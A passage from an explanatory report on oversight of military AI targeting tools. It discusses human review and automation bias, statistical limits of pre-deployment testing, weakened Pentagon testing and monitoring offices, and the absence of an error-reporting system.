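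Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, objects to the line Anthropic drew between autonomous weapons and decision support. She argues that a decision-support system often differs from an autonomous weapon only in having a human in the loop, and that automation bias is likely to affect that person. She concludes that a model too unreliable for autonomous weapons is also too unreliable for decision support.

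Whether Khlaaf is right depends on how people review the model's proposals. Suppose that a model proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. With no review, forces would attack all 50. Reviewers who accepted wrong advice as often as the public did in the aircraft experiment, about 18 percent of the time, would approve nine of the wrong targets. Reviewers who accepted 90 percent of them because they had 20 seconds and a quota would approve 45. In that last case, Khlaaf's phrase "a distinction without a difference" is nearly accurate. In the middle case, review makes the system much safer, though nine wrongful attacks are hardly acceptable.

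Khlaaf also says generative AI is often about 50 percent accurate. That figure is too general to apply to a particular tool, as the wide gap between models on AA-Omniscience suggests, but her objection doesn't depend on it. Anthropic's limit still allowed decision support, which is what the military wants these models for. The Pentagon expects them to "augment warfighter decision-making", as quoted in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. According to Glavcom's summary of the Washington Post, American forces used Anthropic's chatbot to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran.

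Anthropic could fairly reply that a person who has a chance to check is better than no person at all, but the company's safeguard then depends on staffing and deadlines that the customer controls. A contract could instead set conditions for targeting, such as a minimum review time or access to the original evidence. A supplier would struggle to verify compliance on a classified network, so an independent inspector would have to do it.

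### What testing before use can establish

Tests on cases with known answers can put an upper limit on a system's error rate, provided that the cases resemble those in the field. If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the p that solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, p is about 3/n, so 300 tests without an error suggest an error rate below about 1 percent, and 3,000 suggest one below 0.1 percent. If a person takes ten minutes to check each answer, 3,000 tests take 500 hours, or two and a half weeks for five testers. An organisation could do this within the strategy's 30 days. Trials with real users under realistic pressure would take longer, and an organisation in a hurry would probably cut them.

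War changes the inputs. The following invented example has image-recognition software that works well on clear pictures and badly through smoke:

| Kind of picture | Error rate | Share of the test | Share in the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 90% | 40% |
| Smoky or partly hidden | 20% | 10% | 60% |

The same software has an overall error rate of 3.8 percent in the test and 12.8 percent in the war. A commander who receives only the test average has no warning of the increase. If the testers report the error rate for each condition separately, the commander can estimate the new rate from the weather and the latest pictures. This estimate fails when the enemy does something the testers never tried, such as covering launchers with a new kind of netting. Khlaaf thinks language models are also unlikely to cope with novel situations in war.

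Trump's memorandum makes a similar distinction. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions" and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones. It sets no figure for either. Officials had until 3 October to submit standard testing methods for review, and may classify them.

A test of the software alone also misses false entries in its input, like the one at Minab. To find those, testers would have to compare a sample of database entries with recent evidence. They would also have to watch officers use the whole system, to learn which checks the officers wrongly expect it to perform. Testers need to repeat this work after the system is fielded, because the data and the users' habits change.

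The Pentagon's record on monitoring after fielding is patchy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. According to KJZZ, three of the ten officials who answered didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Four said that their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which are guidance rather than binding instructions. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten projects are too few to support an estimate for all of them. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which is partly good news because it means those teams were looking for risks.

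Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. A council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished. Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring.

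Independent testing has shrunk as well. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation reviews major weapons for the Pentagon and Congress. After Hegseth ordered reductions in May 2025, it lost about 74 percent of its staff and nearly 80 percent of its budget, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The office has also taken its annual reports off its public website because, a Pentagon official said, adversaries could use AI to combine them into profiles of American weaknesses. That danger is plausible for detailed results, but the office also removed reports that had been public for years and that adversaries could already have copied. Taxpayers, outside researchers and people in allied countries lost access to these accounts of how well weapons had performed.

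### Whether anyone reports the errors

No public system dedicated to reporting errors by military AI appears to exist. Trump's memorandum defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, including technical malfunctions. But none of its published orders uses the term, so it creates no duty to report an incident. The definition would also miss the most important errors in this field, such as a chatbot fabricating details at its usual rate or a targeting program accurately repeating an old record, because neither involves degraded performance.

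Other channels catch some cases. The armed forces investigate accidents, and the Pentagon has procedures for reports of civilian harm. Those procedures start only when there is harm, so they would not record the ship case, in which nobody was hurt. They are also understaffed. *Letter from Crow, Warren, colleagues to Secretary Hegseth on CHMR-AP IG report* draws on an inspector general's evaluation from May 2026 and describes staff leaving their positions across the department.

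Civil aviation has a better model for near misses. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A military version could protect an analyst who admits pasting an unchecked chatbot answer into a report. In Birmingham, where the use of Copilot was unauthorised, such protection might have revealed the truth weeks earlier. A military system would have to exclude deliberate deception from protection, and it could not replace a criminal inquiry after a wrongful strike.

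Reports alone would not give an error rate. If one headquarters reports 20 errors and another reports five, the second may have better software, fewer outputs or staff who report fewer of the errors they find. To tell these apart, the military would need to record how many outputs each headquarters used and check a random sample of them for unreported errors.
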